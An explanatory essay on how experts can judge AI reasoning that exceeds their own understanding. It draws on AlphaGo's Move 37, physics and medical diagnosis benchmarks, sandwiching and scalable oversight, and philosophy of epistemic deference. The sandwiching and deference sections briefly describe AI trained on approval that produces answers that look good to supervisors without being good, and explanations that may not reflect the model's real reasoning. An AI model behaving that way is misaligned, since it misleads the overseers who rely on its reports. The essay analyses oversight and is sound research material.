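# Deferring to domain experts when AI reasoning exceeds even expert understanding

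## The evaluator who lacks the concepts

People who build or use AI systems often have to decide whether an answer is right when they cannot judge it themselves. They usually ask a specialist, but this is less reliable when the system's reasoning goes beyond what specialists know too. The best-known early example comes from the board game Go.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a Korean professional with 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, placing a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the right-hand edge. A shoulder hit normally presses the opponent's stones towards the edge, which reduces their influence on the rest of the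 board. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* explains that on the fifth line the move seemed instead to give Lee territory.

Michael Redmond, a ninth-dan professional (the highest rank), was commenting on the game in English and took the move for a transmission error, according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a post on a computer science blog. The next day he told the American Go E-Journal that it "really took me by surprise" and that he still did not understand how the program had come to choose it. Lee needed more than 12 minutes to reply. DeepMind's engineers found that the program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there, according to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026). DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, also said afterwards that AlphaGo's own evaluation had pointed to a win from the midway point, while the professional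 commentators could not tell who was ahead, as reported in American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016).

Later verdicts on Move 37 conflict. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. The main developer of KataGo, a free program stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, disagrees in the discussion thread *What was so great about Move 37*. According to modern programs, the move was good, but both players had other moves about as good, Lee's reply was fine, and the balance of the game hardly shifted. Before any search ahead, KataGo's neural network puts about 25% of its weight on the move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) adds that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played on the same point.

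The developer's account is better supported. Anyone can download KataGo and run the position again, whereas Hassabis argues from how the game turned out, and AlphaGo might have won with a different 37th move. But the deciding evidence comes from another program. During the match, *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* had already raised the question of who, other than AlphaGo, could now check the human commentators' opinions. When DeepMind published a full expert commentary that September, by the European champion Fan Hui and two ninth-dan professionals, it included AlphaGo's own real-time assessments (American Go E-Journal, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*, 2016).

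A stronger player would probably not have done much better as commentator. Lee was one of the strongest players alive, and the move surprised him too. The KataGo developer's explanation is that the professionals of 2016 had no feel for the merits of that kind of exchange in that kind of position. If so, choosing a stronger professional would not have supplied the missing judgment.

Ten more years of human progress have moved the limit but not removed it. Lee now describes the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, the current world number one, as that between heaven and earth, according to the Korean journalist 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*. In July 2026 Shin played KataGo with a two-stone head start and lost the first game. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports him saying afterwards that the program's third move was completely unexpected and wiped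 out all his preparation. People do sometimes beat the programs, and PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports a human winning a whole series. According to KataGo's developer, though, professionals who outplay a program do so by calculating sharp tactical fights more exactly, never by judging the overall position better, and move 37 was a matter of overall judgment.

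### Claims, reasoning and the people who judge them

Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot whether she can take out the wall between her kitchen and dining room, and it says she can. That answer is the *claim*, which is what the AI says is true or should be done. The *reasoning* is what led the AI to that claim. Here it might be that the joists overhead run parallel to the wall and that the load path, the route the house's weight takes to the ground, lies elsewhere.

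The homeowner is the *evaluator*, the person who must judge whether the claim is true or the action good. She is a *lay rater* because she has no special training in building. A structural engineer judging the same answer would be a *domain expert*, an evaluator with a specialist's training, experience and standing. If the homeowner doesn't know what a load path is and can't follow the reasoning without that concept, she has a *conceptual gap*. If she knocks down the wall because the chatbot or the engineer told her to, without judging the reasoning herself, she is practising *deference*. An *independent check* is a test of the claim that does not rely on the AI's reasoning. For example, a builder could prop up the ceiling, remove the wall, ease the props a little and measure whether anything sinks.

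Deference is common and often sensible. One amateur in the Move 37 thread says that some standard openings disappeared from games at his level after AlphaGo. Playing them would not have lost anyone the game, but amateurs gave them up "because we have been told they are now bad", though they lack the skill to fully understand why.

### Too long, too foreign, or never stated

An expert may be unable to follow an AI system's reasoning because it is too long to read, because it uses concepts the expert does not have, or because it never appears in the system's output. In all three cases the expert cannot tell whether the system's claim is correct, but each case needs a different remedy.

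Length is the easiest difficulty to deal with. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen gives the example of a book summary that reads well, where an evaluator may have to read the book to find out whether the summary is accurate. An editor understands everything in the book and lacks only time, so the remedy is to allow more time or divide the chapters among several editors. In mathematics, a program can check a proof line by line when the theorem and its proof are written in a computer language. AI systems already prove theorems stated in that form, including DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hassabis describes.

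More time doesn't help an evaluator who lacks a concept. Imagine a surgeon in 1800 who receives a single page blaming infected wounds on bacteria and telling him to boil his instruments. Even if he studied it for a month, or shared it with ten equally able colleagues, none of them could judge it, because the idea that living things too small to see cause disease is not part of their medicine. Their training might even make them more likely to reject the page, since it gives them a rival explanation. The surgeon needs someone who already has the concept to teach it to him.

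Other systems give an answer without an argument. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, outputs a structure but no explanation of why the protein folds that way. A system is *opaque* when its reasoning is not available in a form people can read. More time or teaching doesn't help a biologist follow such reasoning, because there is no written argument to study. Researchers can try to recover the reasoning from the system's internal workings, or they can test the answers without it.

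Only the surgeon has a conceptual gap in the strict sense. The editor has every concept the summary requires. The biologist may or may not have the concepts needed to understand AlphaFold's calculations, and cannot find out while the reasoning stays hidden.

Real cases, including move 37, mix these conditions. The KataGo developer says that the plausible continuations, and the shapes they lead to, are obvious to a player, so length was not the obstacle. The hard part was judging whether those shapes would prove good over the next 50 to 100 moves. AlphaGo was also opaque, since it gave the players only a point on the board. There was probably a gap in the players' intuition as well. The developer doubts that anyone could usefully put the missing intuition into words, and expects that professionals who have it today got it more from practice with the programs than from reasons they could recite.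 A transcript of AlphaGo's calculations might therefore not have helped Redmond understand the move.

### Understanding a claim and having good grounds for it

An evaluator who cannot follow the reasoning behind a claim may still be fully justified in believing it, because they can have good evidence that it is true without understanding what makes it true. That evidence can be a successful test or the source's *track record*, which is how often the source has been right on past claims that someone checked independently.

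Players can adopt the same Go move with or without understanding why it works. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) discusses an early invasion of the corner that textbooks had long discouraged. The standard follow-up won the corner for the invader but gave the opponent too much influence over the surrounding board. AlphaGo left out several of the standard exchanges, so the invader still took territory and conceded only moderate influence. A player who sees that trade-off understands why the move works. Another may play it only because programs that beat everyone do. The second player is just as right about the move as the first and has good grounds for it, but doesn't understand it.

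People can also feel that they understand something on poor grounds. Go Magic offers an appealing explanation of AlphaGo's move 37 in familiar Go terms, saying that the stone linked distant parts of the board, supported several weak groups and prepared later attacks. But Go Magic already knew that AlphaGo had won, and its explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that the move barely changed the balance of the game. The KataGo developer warns that a verbal explanation of such a move is likely to be "merely curiosity-stopping". An evaluator who asks a system to explain itself runs the same risk, because an explanation that uses concepts the evaluator already has may satisfy them without being the system's actual reason.

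Even good grounds for trusting an AI can mislead. AlphaGo won the first three games of its match against Lee, then lost the fourth after answering his 78th move with a run of bad replies. According to Go Magic, stronger programs have since shown that AlphaGo was still comfortably ahead after Lee's move, so the replies lost it the game. A spectator who trusted those replies because of the three wins would have been sensible but wrong. The wins were also evidence about whole games, while the spectator needed to judge individual moves. Huyen makes the general point with chess, where it is easier to judge who won than how strong one move was.

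### Whether experts solve the problem or move it

Huyen notes that human experts were until recently the final judges of many AI models. A fraud detector was considered good if it matched professional fraud analysts, and a diagnostic model if its advice agreed with experienced doctors. Once a system outperforms the experts at a task, they can no longer serve as the standard for it. Huyen compares the evaluator to a student who has to mark the teacher's solution. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the wider problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

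Replacing lay raters with domain experts solves this problem when the experts have the concepts that the AI's reasoning uses. In the kitchen wall example, the homeowner doesn't know what a load path is, but the engineer does and can check the chatbot's reasoning for mistakes. If the chatbot instead justified removing the wall by a principle of structural mechanics that no engineer knew, the homeowner would defer to the engineer, and the engineer would defer to the chatbot unless he refused to answer or found a way to test the claim. His *endorsement*, the statement that others should accept the claim, would look the same in both cases, so the homeowner could not tell from it whether anyone had followed the reasoning.

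Go players have relied on a chain of this kind for ten years. Amateurs take openings on the word of others, and professional commentators work from a program's assessments. This works because every game ends in a result that anyone can count. Engineers, doctors and mathematicians can also check whether a claim they could not follow was right, though some of their methods are slow and others are partial. Experts in other fields may have no way to check.

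## What experts add to lay judgment, and where it runs out

The case for asking experts rests on three premises:

1. Lay raters misjudge an AI system's claims because they lack certain concepts.
2. Domain experts have those concepts.
3. The AI's reasoning uses no concepts beyond the ones experts have.

If all three hold, domain experts with enough time can judge what lay raters cannot. The first two are largely true. The third was safe to assume while AI systems were weaker than the specialists who checked them, but it is now the most doubtful of the three.

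### What lay raters lack and specialists have

Huyen observes that most people can tell when a first grader's solution to a maths problem is wrong, but few can do the same at PhD level. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations supplied by specialists. One was to find the Page time of a black string, which is roughly when information begins to escape from a stretched-out relative of a black hole. The nearest published calculation is for a five-dimensional spacetime, but the problem has four dimensions. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas anyway. A lay rater would have found the equations plausible either way, but the physicists say the mistake would have been obvious to an expert.

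In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the work of a field, such as building a detector or removing an appendix. *Interactional expertise* is enough fluency in the field's language to discuss the work with practitioners, without being able to do it oneself. People acquire it through long conversation with practitioners, not through reading alone. Collins, who had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, took a test in which he and a physicist from the field answered the same questions. Nine researchers in the field then tried to identify the physicist's answers. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins.

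This helps the case for asking experts, because it suggests that people can judge work they could not have produced. Journal editors and heads of research do it routinely. But people acquire interactional expertise by talking with a community that already uses the relevant concepts. If an AI system's reasoning uses a concept that no person uses, experts have nobody to learn the language from.

The choice of expert also matters a great deal. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems. Someone who works on black strings would probably not know the terminology in the problem about air flowing over a flat plate. Almost every physicist lacks most of the concepts that the field as a whole has. When an AI system's answer draws on several specialties, each specialist may be able to vouch for one part, but there may be nobody who can vouch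 for how the parts fit together.

### Intuition outside the range of practice

Experts rarely check every step of what they judge. Much of their value lies in quick recognition, as when a radiologist sees that a scan looks wrong before she can say why. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied fire commanders and others who decide well under pressure, give two conditions for trusting such recognition. The environment must be regular enough that visible cues predict what follows, and the person must have had long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters work in environments too irregular to learn. Kahneman and Klein add that an expert's confidence is a poor sign that the conditions hold, and that professionals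 often have real skill at some of their tasks and little at others without knowing which are which.

Suppose an AI system produces something better than anything the expert has seen. The expert has had little feedback on work like this, because they practiced only on moves, diagnoses or proofs that people had produced. The commentator who mistook move 37 for a transmission error, for example, had had little chance to learn how such moves turn out. The environment itself may be as regular as before, since the programs didn't change the rules of Go or the chemistry of the body.

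The cues experts use to judge human work may also mislead them about an AI agent's work. A human author who has found the right paper and handles its notation well has probably done the rest of the work carefully too, but an AI agent may not have. On one problem in TheoPhysEval, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 found the relevant paper but used the paper's starting data instead of the different data given in the question. A referee who relied on signs of scholarship would have found the answer reassuring.

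Experts can correct their intuition through new practice when results come quickly. Go professionals can now have a program evaluate any position in seconds. A doctor may wait ten years to learn whether an unfamiliar treatment prevents heart attacks, and by then the system that recommended it will be long out of date.

### Being outperformed without being out of one's depth

When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao compared it to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". Huyen recalls the joke that followed, that if grading a model already takes one of the brightest minds alive, nobody will be qualified to grade its successors. AI systems have since overtaken specialists at some tasks. This alone does not refute the premise that their reasoning uses only concepts experts have, because a system can outperform specialists by being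 faster, more careful or better read than any person.

TheoPhysEval looks like a case of this. Its organisers asked for problems with a known answer that was easy to verify, hard to guess and absent from the literature. They call these "turn-the-crank" problems because known techniques are used to extend an existing result. They estimate that a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, got 49 of the 50 final answers right at an average cost of under $3. Opus 5.5 got 46, and the weakest of the five agents got 21. Each agent ran only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

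The organisers at first marked Astra wrong on several more problems. When they reviewed these problems with the specialists who had set them, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every case.

This is strong evidence that Astra calculates at least as accurately as the specialists who wrote the answer key. It is weaker evidence about how well specialists judge answers. Their first verdict counted better answers as mistakes, which is worrying, but they could see their own errors once they knew where to look, so they had the concepts they needed. They looked again only because their answers differed from Astra's, so a mistake shared by both would have passed. Because the grading compared final numbers, the study did not measure how well a physicist can tell a sound derivation from an unsound one without already having the answer.

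Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has beaten doctors by a much wider margin. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file provides the answers and test results. Twenty-one physicians with a median of 12 years' experience tried the 56 most recent cases without books or search engines. They got 20% right on average, and the best got 41%. MAI-DxO uses one language model to play a panel of five doctors with different roles. It scored between 80% and 86% on the full set, depending on how much testing it could order.

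*Science* published a later version of the study in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system scored 83% on the difficult cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references and 22% for those who could not. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The gap between 22% and 36% suggests that textbooks and online references contained some of the knowledge the physicians lacked.

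None of this shows that MAI-DxO uses concepts unknown to medicine. The physicians in the 2025 study were all generalists, and the *Science* version did not include specialist teams either. Doctors had already reached and published every correct diagnosis in the test, so none could have been beyond medical understanding. One case, in which a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated, shows the kind of advantage the system had. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, focused on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel version considered what poisons a patient might find in a hospital and asked whether he had drunk hand sanitiser, which he had. Perhaps few doctors would have thought to ask this, but any doctor can understand why it was worth asking.

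The study also doesn't show how well physicians would judge the system's diagnoses, because in the main comparison they produced their own. Some of Microsoft's in-house physicians graded 112 diagnoses, half of them MAI-DxO's, to test the program that marked the answers, and they disagreed with it on five. But they were comparing each answer with a published diagnosis, which doesn't require being able to solve the case. A doctor on a ward has no such answer to check against and must decide whether a system that is right 83% of the time is right about this patient. The 2025 benchmark also included no healthy patients, so it could not show how often the system finds a disease that is not there.

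Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, in which researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones. Where the two differ, only the later course of the illness can show which was right.

### When the experts' marks turn wrong

In chess, programs have already surpassed the experts, a point these two studies do not reach. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines someone in 1970 measuring chess programs by having grandmasters grade their moves. The method would have worked for decades. It would have begun to fail in the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won, and ten years later their grades would have been meaningless. This did not matter in practice, because programs can be ranked by playing one another.

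Manheim is concerned with fields that have no such contest. Suppose a system correctly reports cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see any. If the radiologists' labels are the standard, the report counts as a false alarm, and the system's score falls because it has become better than they are. Someone could discover the mistake by checking which patients developed visible tumours a year later, though Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would. Mistakes about treatment are harder to discover. If a system prescribes a drug that doctors believe is harmful in that patient's condition, they will refuse to give it, so there will be no outcome to show that they were wrong.

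These medical cases are hypothetical, but the answer key in TheoPhysEval failed in the same way on a small scale. The specialists could correct it because each problem had one definite answer, which they could work out again. Other expert judgments cannot be checked this way. Chandra and colleagues report, from experience and without measurements, that present agents have poor taste in research problems and dwell on details a human might find uninteresting. They conclude that experts must still choose the direction. They are probably right about the agents of 2026. But physicists would probably judge an agent the same way if it chose problems better than they did for reasons they had not learned to appreciate, and it is hard to say what would alert them to the difference.

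The third premise therefore holds for some tasks and fails for others. An expert may follow everything a system does in one part of a field and be lost in the next. Because confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy, as Kahneman and Klein warn, the expert may not notice the change.

### Sandwiching, and what it needs at the top

Researchers can study how people cope with a model that knows more than they do while other people still know more than the model. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed choosing a task at which a model can outdo one group of people but not another. For medical advice, the lower group might be crowdworkers without medical training and the upper group doctors. The approach is called *sandwiching* because the model's ability falls between those of the two groups. The crowdworkers must train the model, using whatever tools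 and procedures the researchers can devise, until its advice is as good as if doctors had trained it. The doctors assess the result but take no part in the training.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People without specialist knowledge answered hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable language model, and they did better than the model alone or people alone. The researchers could tell because the questions had an answer key.

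Without doctors, crowdworkers can still train the model, and its advice will still sound better and better to them. But nobody can tell whether the tools have brought the crowdworkers closer to the truth or only made them easier to satisfy. Researchers would catch this failure if they had doctors who knew more than the model, but without such doctors it looks exactly like success. A comment on Cotra's post calls this by far the most likely way for the whole approach to fail, with people getting "something designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good". The commenter adds that supervisors may not understand their own wishes in enough detail to ask the right questions about a design.

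If doctors take the crowdworkers' place, someone who knows more than doctors has to mark the results, and repeating this step soon leaves no one more expert to do the marking. An independent check can sometimes be used instead. Researchers could, for instance, ask doctors to oversee a diagnostic model on old cases and keep the biopsy results hidden until the end. This would measure how well specialists supervise a system better than themselves, but only on questions that a biopsy can answer. Using the same methods on other questions means assuming that they carry over.

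Cotra presented such projects as practice for supervising models that surpass all humans. They can still serve that purpose, though their failures are more informative than their successes. If a method leaves crowdworkers fooled on answers that doctors can check, there is little reason to trust it on answers that no one can check. But a method that works where doctors can check might still fail on reasoning they could not follow.

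### Whether judging is easier than producing

Many researchers are more optimistic, because judging a piece of work is often easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made this argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). People can compare two smartphones without knowing how to build one, and spectators can see who is winning a match they could not play in. If this holds generally, experts could keep judging AI systems for some time after the systems overtake them.

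The argument is strongest where the answer contains everything needed to test it. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take years of computing, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. The check works even if no one understands how the system found the factors. The one problem that Astra failed in TheoPhysEval is similar. It gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. Anyone given a candidate equation can solve it, plot the result and compare it with the original curve, even if they would never have found the equation themselves.

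For most of the other problems in that collection, an expert cannot tell by looking whether an answer is right. A physicist given only a number for the Page time of the black string would have to do the calculation herself, which took one of the original paper's co-authors about a day. The answers were easy to verify only because a specialist had already produced them. If the agent also supplies its derivation, she can read that instead, which will probably save time if she knows the techniques it uses.

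Rejecting is also easier than accepting. A single mistake can invalidate a derivation, and a good reader may find it in minutes. Accepting the derivation means believing it contains no mistakes, and a reader who has found none may have looked in the wrong places. The specialists whose solutions turned out to be flawed were experts on their own problems and still missed the errors. A claim such as "this drug is safe" or "this is the best move" depends on everything that might happen later, so reading alone can never rule out every mistake.

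Leike's smartphone example works because a phone's faults show up in use, so the buyer can notice them without knowing any engineering. An expert who lacks a concept behind a claim has to look for a similar way to check it by its results. If the only way to judge the claim is to follow the reasoning behind it, the expert can't judge it without the missing concept, just as the author couldn't have produced it without that concept. But the surgeon of 1800 could have tested whether boiling instruments helped without knowing about germs, by boiling them for half of his patients and counting the infections.

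## Deferring to an expert who cannot follow the reasoning either

The surgeon's patients could not have run that trial. If he had boiled his instruments because of the page, they would have been trusting him while he trusted whoever wrote the page. The original source in such a chain of trust is now often an AI system. An expert witness in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit used ChatGPT to help create his report, and it went badly for him at trial, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026). Anyone who accepted the report was relying partly on ChatGPT, even if they didn't know it.

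### Borrowed reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that if you have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, you have good reasons to believe the claim, even if you don't know the expert's reasons. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. No single author could have done all the work or justified every part of the result, so each had to trust the others for much of it. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes more rational not to think for yourself.

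But he held that one person can rely on a second who relies on a third only if the chain ends with someone who has the evidence. In the kitchen wall example, the chain ends with the engineer if he can follow the chatbot's reasoning. If he can't, it ends with the chatbot, and the homeowner has good reasons only if a chatbot can stand in for the person with the evidence.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that a scientist may justifiably believe the result of a computer simulation without following the whole calculation, which may have more steps than anyone could survey. It is enough that the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it gives true results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from testing the program against its mathematics and against measurements, from checking that the result survives changes in the model, from a history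 of successful use, and from the knowledge of experts. Durán and Karin Jongsma later argued that trust in medical AI also depends on reliable outputs and does not necessarily require transparency, as Lange notes in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025). Alex John London similarly argues for accuracy over explanation in medicine.

This is how people treat thermometers, and it seems right for AI systems too. But it leaves the engineer's role in the chain unclear. Durán and Formanek's list includes expert knowledge, yet if an expert knows only that a system has usually been right, his approval adds no evidence beyond the system's track record. Whether a system is right "most of the time" also depends on which cases one counts, a difficulty philosophers call the *generality problem*. A program might be right about 95% of all chest scans but only 60% of scans showing a rare lung disease, and a patient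 who may have that disease needs the lower figure.

### The expert as novice

Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) is about a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that the novice can use:

- the arguments the experts give, including their replies to each other
- the agreement of other experts
- assessments by people who judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials
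- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

When an AI system's reasoning exceeds a specialist's understanding, she is in much the same position as Goldman's novice, although she knows far more about the subject.

Goldman accepted that a novice cannot judge the technical premises of an argument, but he thought she might still learn something from the course of the debate, for example if one expert rebuts every objection and the other does not. He warned that quick, smooth replies are a doubtful sign, because a well-coached witness can give them too. Language models make this problem worse. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) discuss the *chain of thought*, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Writing it tends to make the answer more accurate, but the text may not represent the process that produced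 the answer, and users often see only a summary or a status label. They also cite research in which people trusted a system more because it gave an explanation, even when the explanation was random. They deny that these models understand anything, but one can accept their warning about explanations without accepting that. A specialist can still use a model's argument to reject a claim if she finds a mistake in a step she understands.

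Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement is no further evidence that he is right, because they would have agreed with him even if he were wrong. Similarly, when a specialist puts her question to three chatbots that all learned from the same texts, their agreement may add nothing to the first answer. A majority vote of experts also loses value when they have all consulted the same AI system.

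Credentials mean less for AI systems than for people. A medical board can examine a young doctor because the examiners know medicine. If a system knows more than its examiners, they can only check whether its answers turn out to be right, so a licence or a benchmark score summarizes its track record.

A specialist can still look for evidence of bias by checking who built a system and how. Lange points out that AI systems don't face the social and economic pressures that sway human experts. Their developers do, however. A company that sells a diagnostic program earns more when doctors take its advice, and training a model on people's approval teaches it to give answers that people like. What the specialist finds will more often lower her trust in the system than raise it.

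A track record is the evidence least weakened when even the expert cannot follow the reasoning. In Goldman's example, an astronomer predicts an eclipse from calculations that a novice cannot check, but the novice can see whether the eclipse happens. Such evidence is in one respect better for programs than for people, since a hospital can test a program on thousands of old cases and then use exactly the same version on new patients, which it cannot do with a doctor. But the record applies only to the version tested, and developers often replace their models.

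The homeowner can read a track record too, so the specialist has to contribute something else. She may be able to tell whether this case resembles the test cases, or she may know facts about the case that the system never received. She can also work out her own answer and compare it with the system's.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about patients and gets 950 right. A specialist answers the same questions without seeing the AI's answers and gets 800 right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so she does equally well on the questions the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong.

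They are then both right on 760 questions (95% of 80%) and both wrong on 10 (5% of 20%). Because each question has only two possible answers, they agree on all 770, and the shared answer is right 98.7% of the time. They disagree on the other 230, of which the AI gets 190 right (82.6%) and the specialist 40.

Someone who had to choose an answer with no further information should always take the AI's, even when the specialist disagrees. Her verdict is valuable because it shows where the AI's mistakes are likely to be. Of the AI's 50 mistakes, 40 are among the 230 cases where the two disagree. If the hospital can afford a conclusive biopsy for 230 patients, it will correct 40 mistakes by choosing those cases, but can expect to correct only 11 or 12 by choosing patients at random.

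If the specialist merely copies the AI, they agree on all 1,000 questions, but 50 of the answers are still wrong and nothing indicates which. The table shows less extreme cases, with the AI right 95% of the time in each.

| How the specialist answers | They agree | AI right when they agree | AI right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, 80% right | 77% | 98.7% | 82.6% |
| Copies on half the questions, independently on the rest | 88.5% | 96.6% | 82.6% |
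| Without copying, 80% right, but makes 40 of the AI's 50 mistakes | 83% | 95.2% | 94.1% |
| Guesses | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Independently, 30% right | 32% | 89.1% | 97.8% |
| Copies every time | 100% | 95% | no cases |

The specialist who makes 40 of the AI's 50 mistakes is the most worrying because she is not at fault. She does her own work, but she may have learned from the same textbooks as the AI and so make the same mistakes. Her agreement raises the chance that the answer is right from 95% to only 95.2%, and telling experts not to copy the AI will not prevent this.

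The specialist who guesses has a conceptual gap and answers anyway. Her answer is fully independent of the AI's, but her agreement is no evidence that the AI is right. The specialist who is right 30% of the time is like a surgeon in 1800, whose training gave him a rival theory of infection. An AI answer that she endorses is less likely to be right than the AI's answers usually are.

An average can hide a mixture of these cases. Out of 1,000 questions, a specialist might get 600 right because she has the concepts they need, and 200 of the other 400 right by guessing, for an overall score of 80%. Her endorsement would settle any question in the first group but would be no evidence about those in the second, so a listener needs to know which group a question belongs to. Kahneman and Klein's work suggests that the specialist may not know which group it is in either.

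### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

The same figures are relevant to a dispute about what people should do with their own opinion once an authority has spoken. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons about the question rather than be added to them. She adapted this idea, known as *pre-emption*, from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. On this view, a patient who recognises her cardiologist as an authority should not trust the diagnosis any less because her chest pain feels like indigestion.

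The main argument for pre-emption is that when an authority has a better track record than you do, sometimes following your own view instead will make you right less often. The specialist in the example gets 950 answers right if she always defers to the AI. If she follows her own judgment in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gains 20 right answers and loses 95, which leaves her with 875.

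But a specialist wouldn't choose at random. Before she considers any special reason, the odds in a disagreement are 19 to 4 against her. To justify overriding the AI, a reason therefore has to be more than 4.75 times as likely to occur when she is right as when she is wrong. A feeling of confidence probably does not meet that standard, but a blood test that came back after the AI gave its answer might. Suppose she has such a result in 30 of the 40 disagreements where she is right and in 10 of the 190 where she is wrong. If she overrides the AI only when she has one, she scores 970, more than the AI alone.

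Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority. Lange attributes to Goldman the view that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for them. Rico Hauswald argues in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that AI systems can be authorities, and Lange agrees that some probably are, if authority depends on being reliable and better placed to know. This seems the right test for the specialist's purposes, because the 950 correct answers are just as useful to her even if the system has no beliefs.

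Lange nevertheless rejects pre-emption for AI. He takes three familiar objections to it and argues that each is stronger against machines:

- An authority can overlook something that the person deferring to it knows, and an AI system's good record makes people assume that it has already considered everything.
- Deference can keep people loyal to a bad authority. AI systems show few of the signs, such as hesitation or incoherence, that give a bad human authority away.
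- A doctor who drops her own reasons in favour of an unexplained output has no reasons left that concern the patient.

The objection about overlooked information is the strongest of these, as the late blood test shows. The objection about warning signs fits image classifiers better than chatbots, which express doubt and give reasons, though Lack and colleagues would reply that those reasons may not be the real ones. The doctor who gives up her own reasons loses understanding but makes more correct diagnoses in the short run. Her accuracy may suffer later. Lange warns of "expertise atrophy", in which specialists who always defer lose the skill to notice when the system fails.

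He proposes a *total evidence* view, on which an AI system's output is one reason to weigh along with the user's others. The user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference under any of four conditions:

1. *Domain mismatch*: the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
2. *Reliability undermining*: there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
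3. *Conflicting authority*: a human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
4. *Novel evidence*: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange's view is closer to pre-emption than it first appears, because when none of his conditions holds, the user defers whatever her own reasons. A defender of pre-emption could also accept domain mismatch, undermined reliability and conflicting authority, since all three are grounds for doubting that the system is an authority on the question. The remaining dispute is over novel evidence, where the blood test example supports Lange. However, his condition sets no threshold for that evidence, so a specialist could use it to justify following any hunch. In the example, she would need evidence strong enough to outweigh odds of 19 to 4 in the system's favour. Her disagreement alone would not count as a conflicting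 authority either, because she is right 80% of the time and the system 95%, so their reliability is not comparable.

A specialist who cannot follow a program's reasoning may still notice when a case differs from those the program was tested on. A radiologist, for example, may know that a program was tested only on adults and that this patient is six years old. A layperson who had seen the same track record might not think to ask whether it applies to a child.

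### What an endorsement has to contain

Two specialists might both write "I agree with the system's diagnosis" after doing different things. The first examined the patient and reached the same diagnosis on her own before reading the system's output, while the second read the output and found it plausible. The patient sees the same sentence in both cases, but with the figures above, the diagnosis is 98.7% likely to be right in the first case and may be only 95% likely to be right in the second.

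An endorsement adds to the AI's own track record only if the expert would have been less likely to give it had the AI been wrong. Goldman's guru fails this test with his followers, and so does a specialist who copies. To let other people apply the test, the expert has to tell them several things:

- whether she reached her own answer before she saw the AI's, and how often she is right on questions of this kind
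- which steps of the reasoning she followed and which she took on trust
- what track record she is relying on, who measured it, and why this case is like the ones in it
- what she knows about the case that the AI did not

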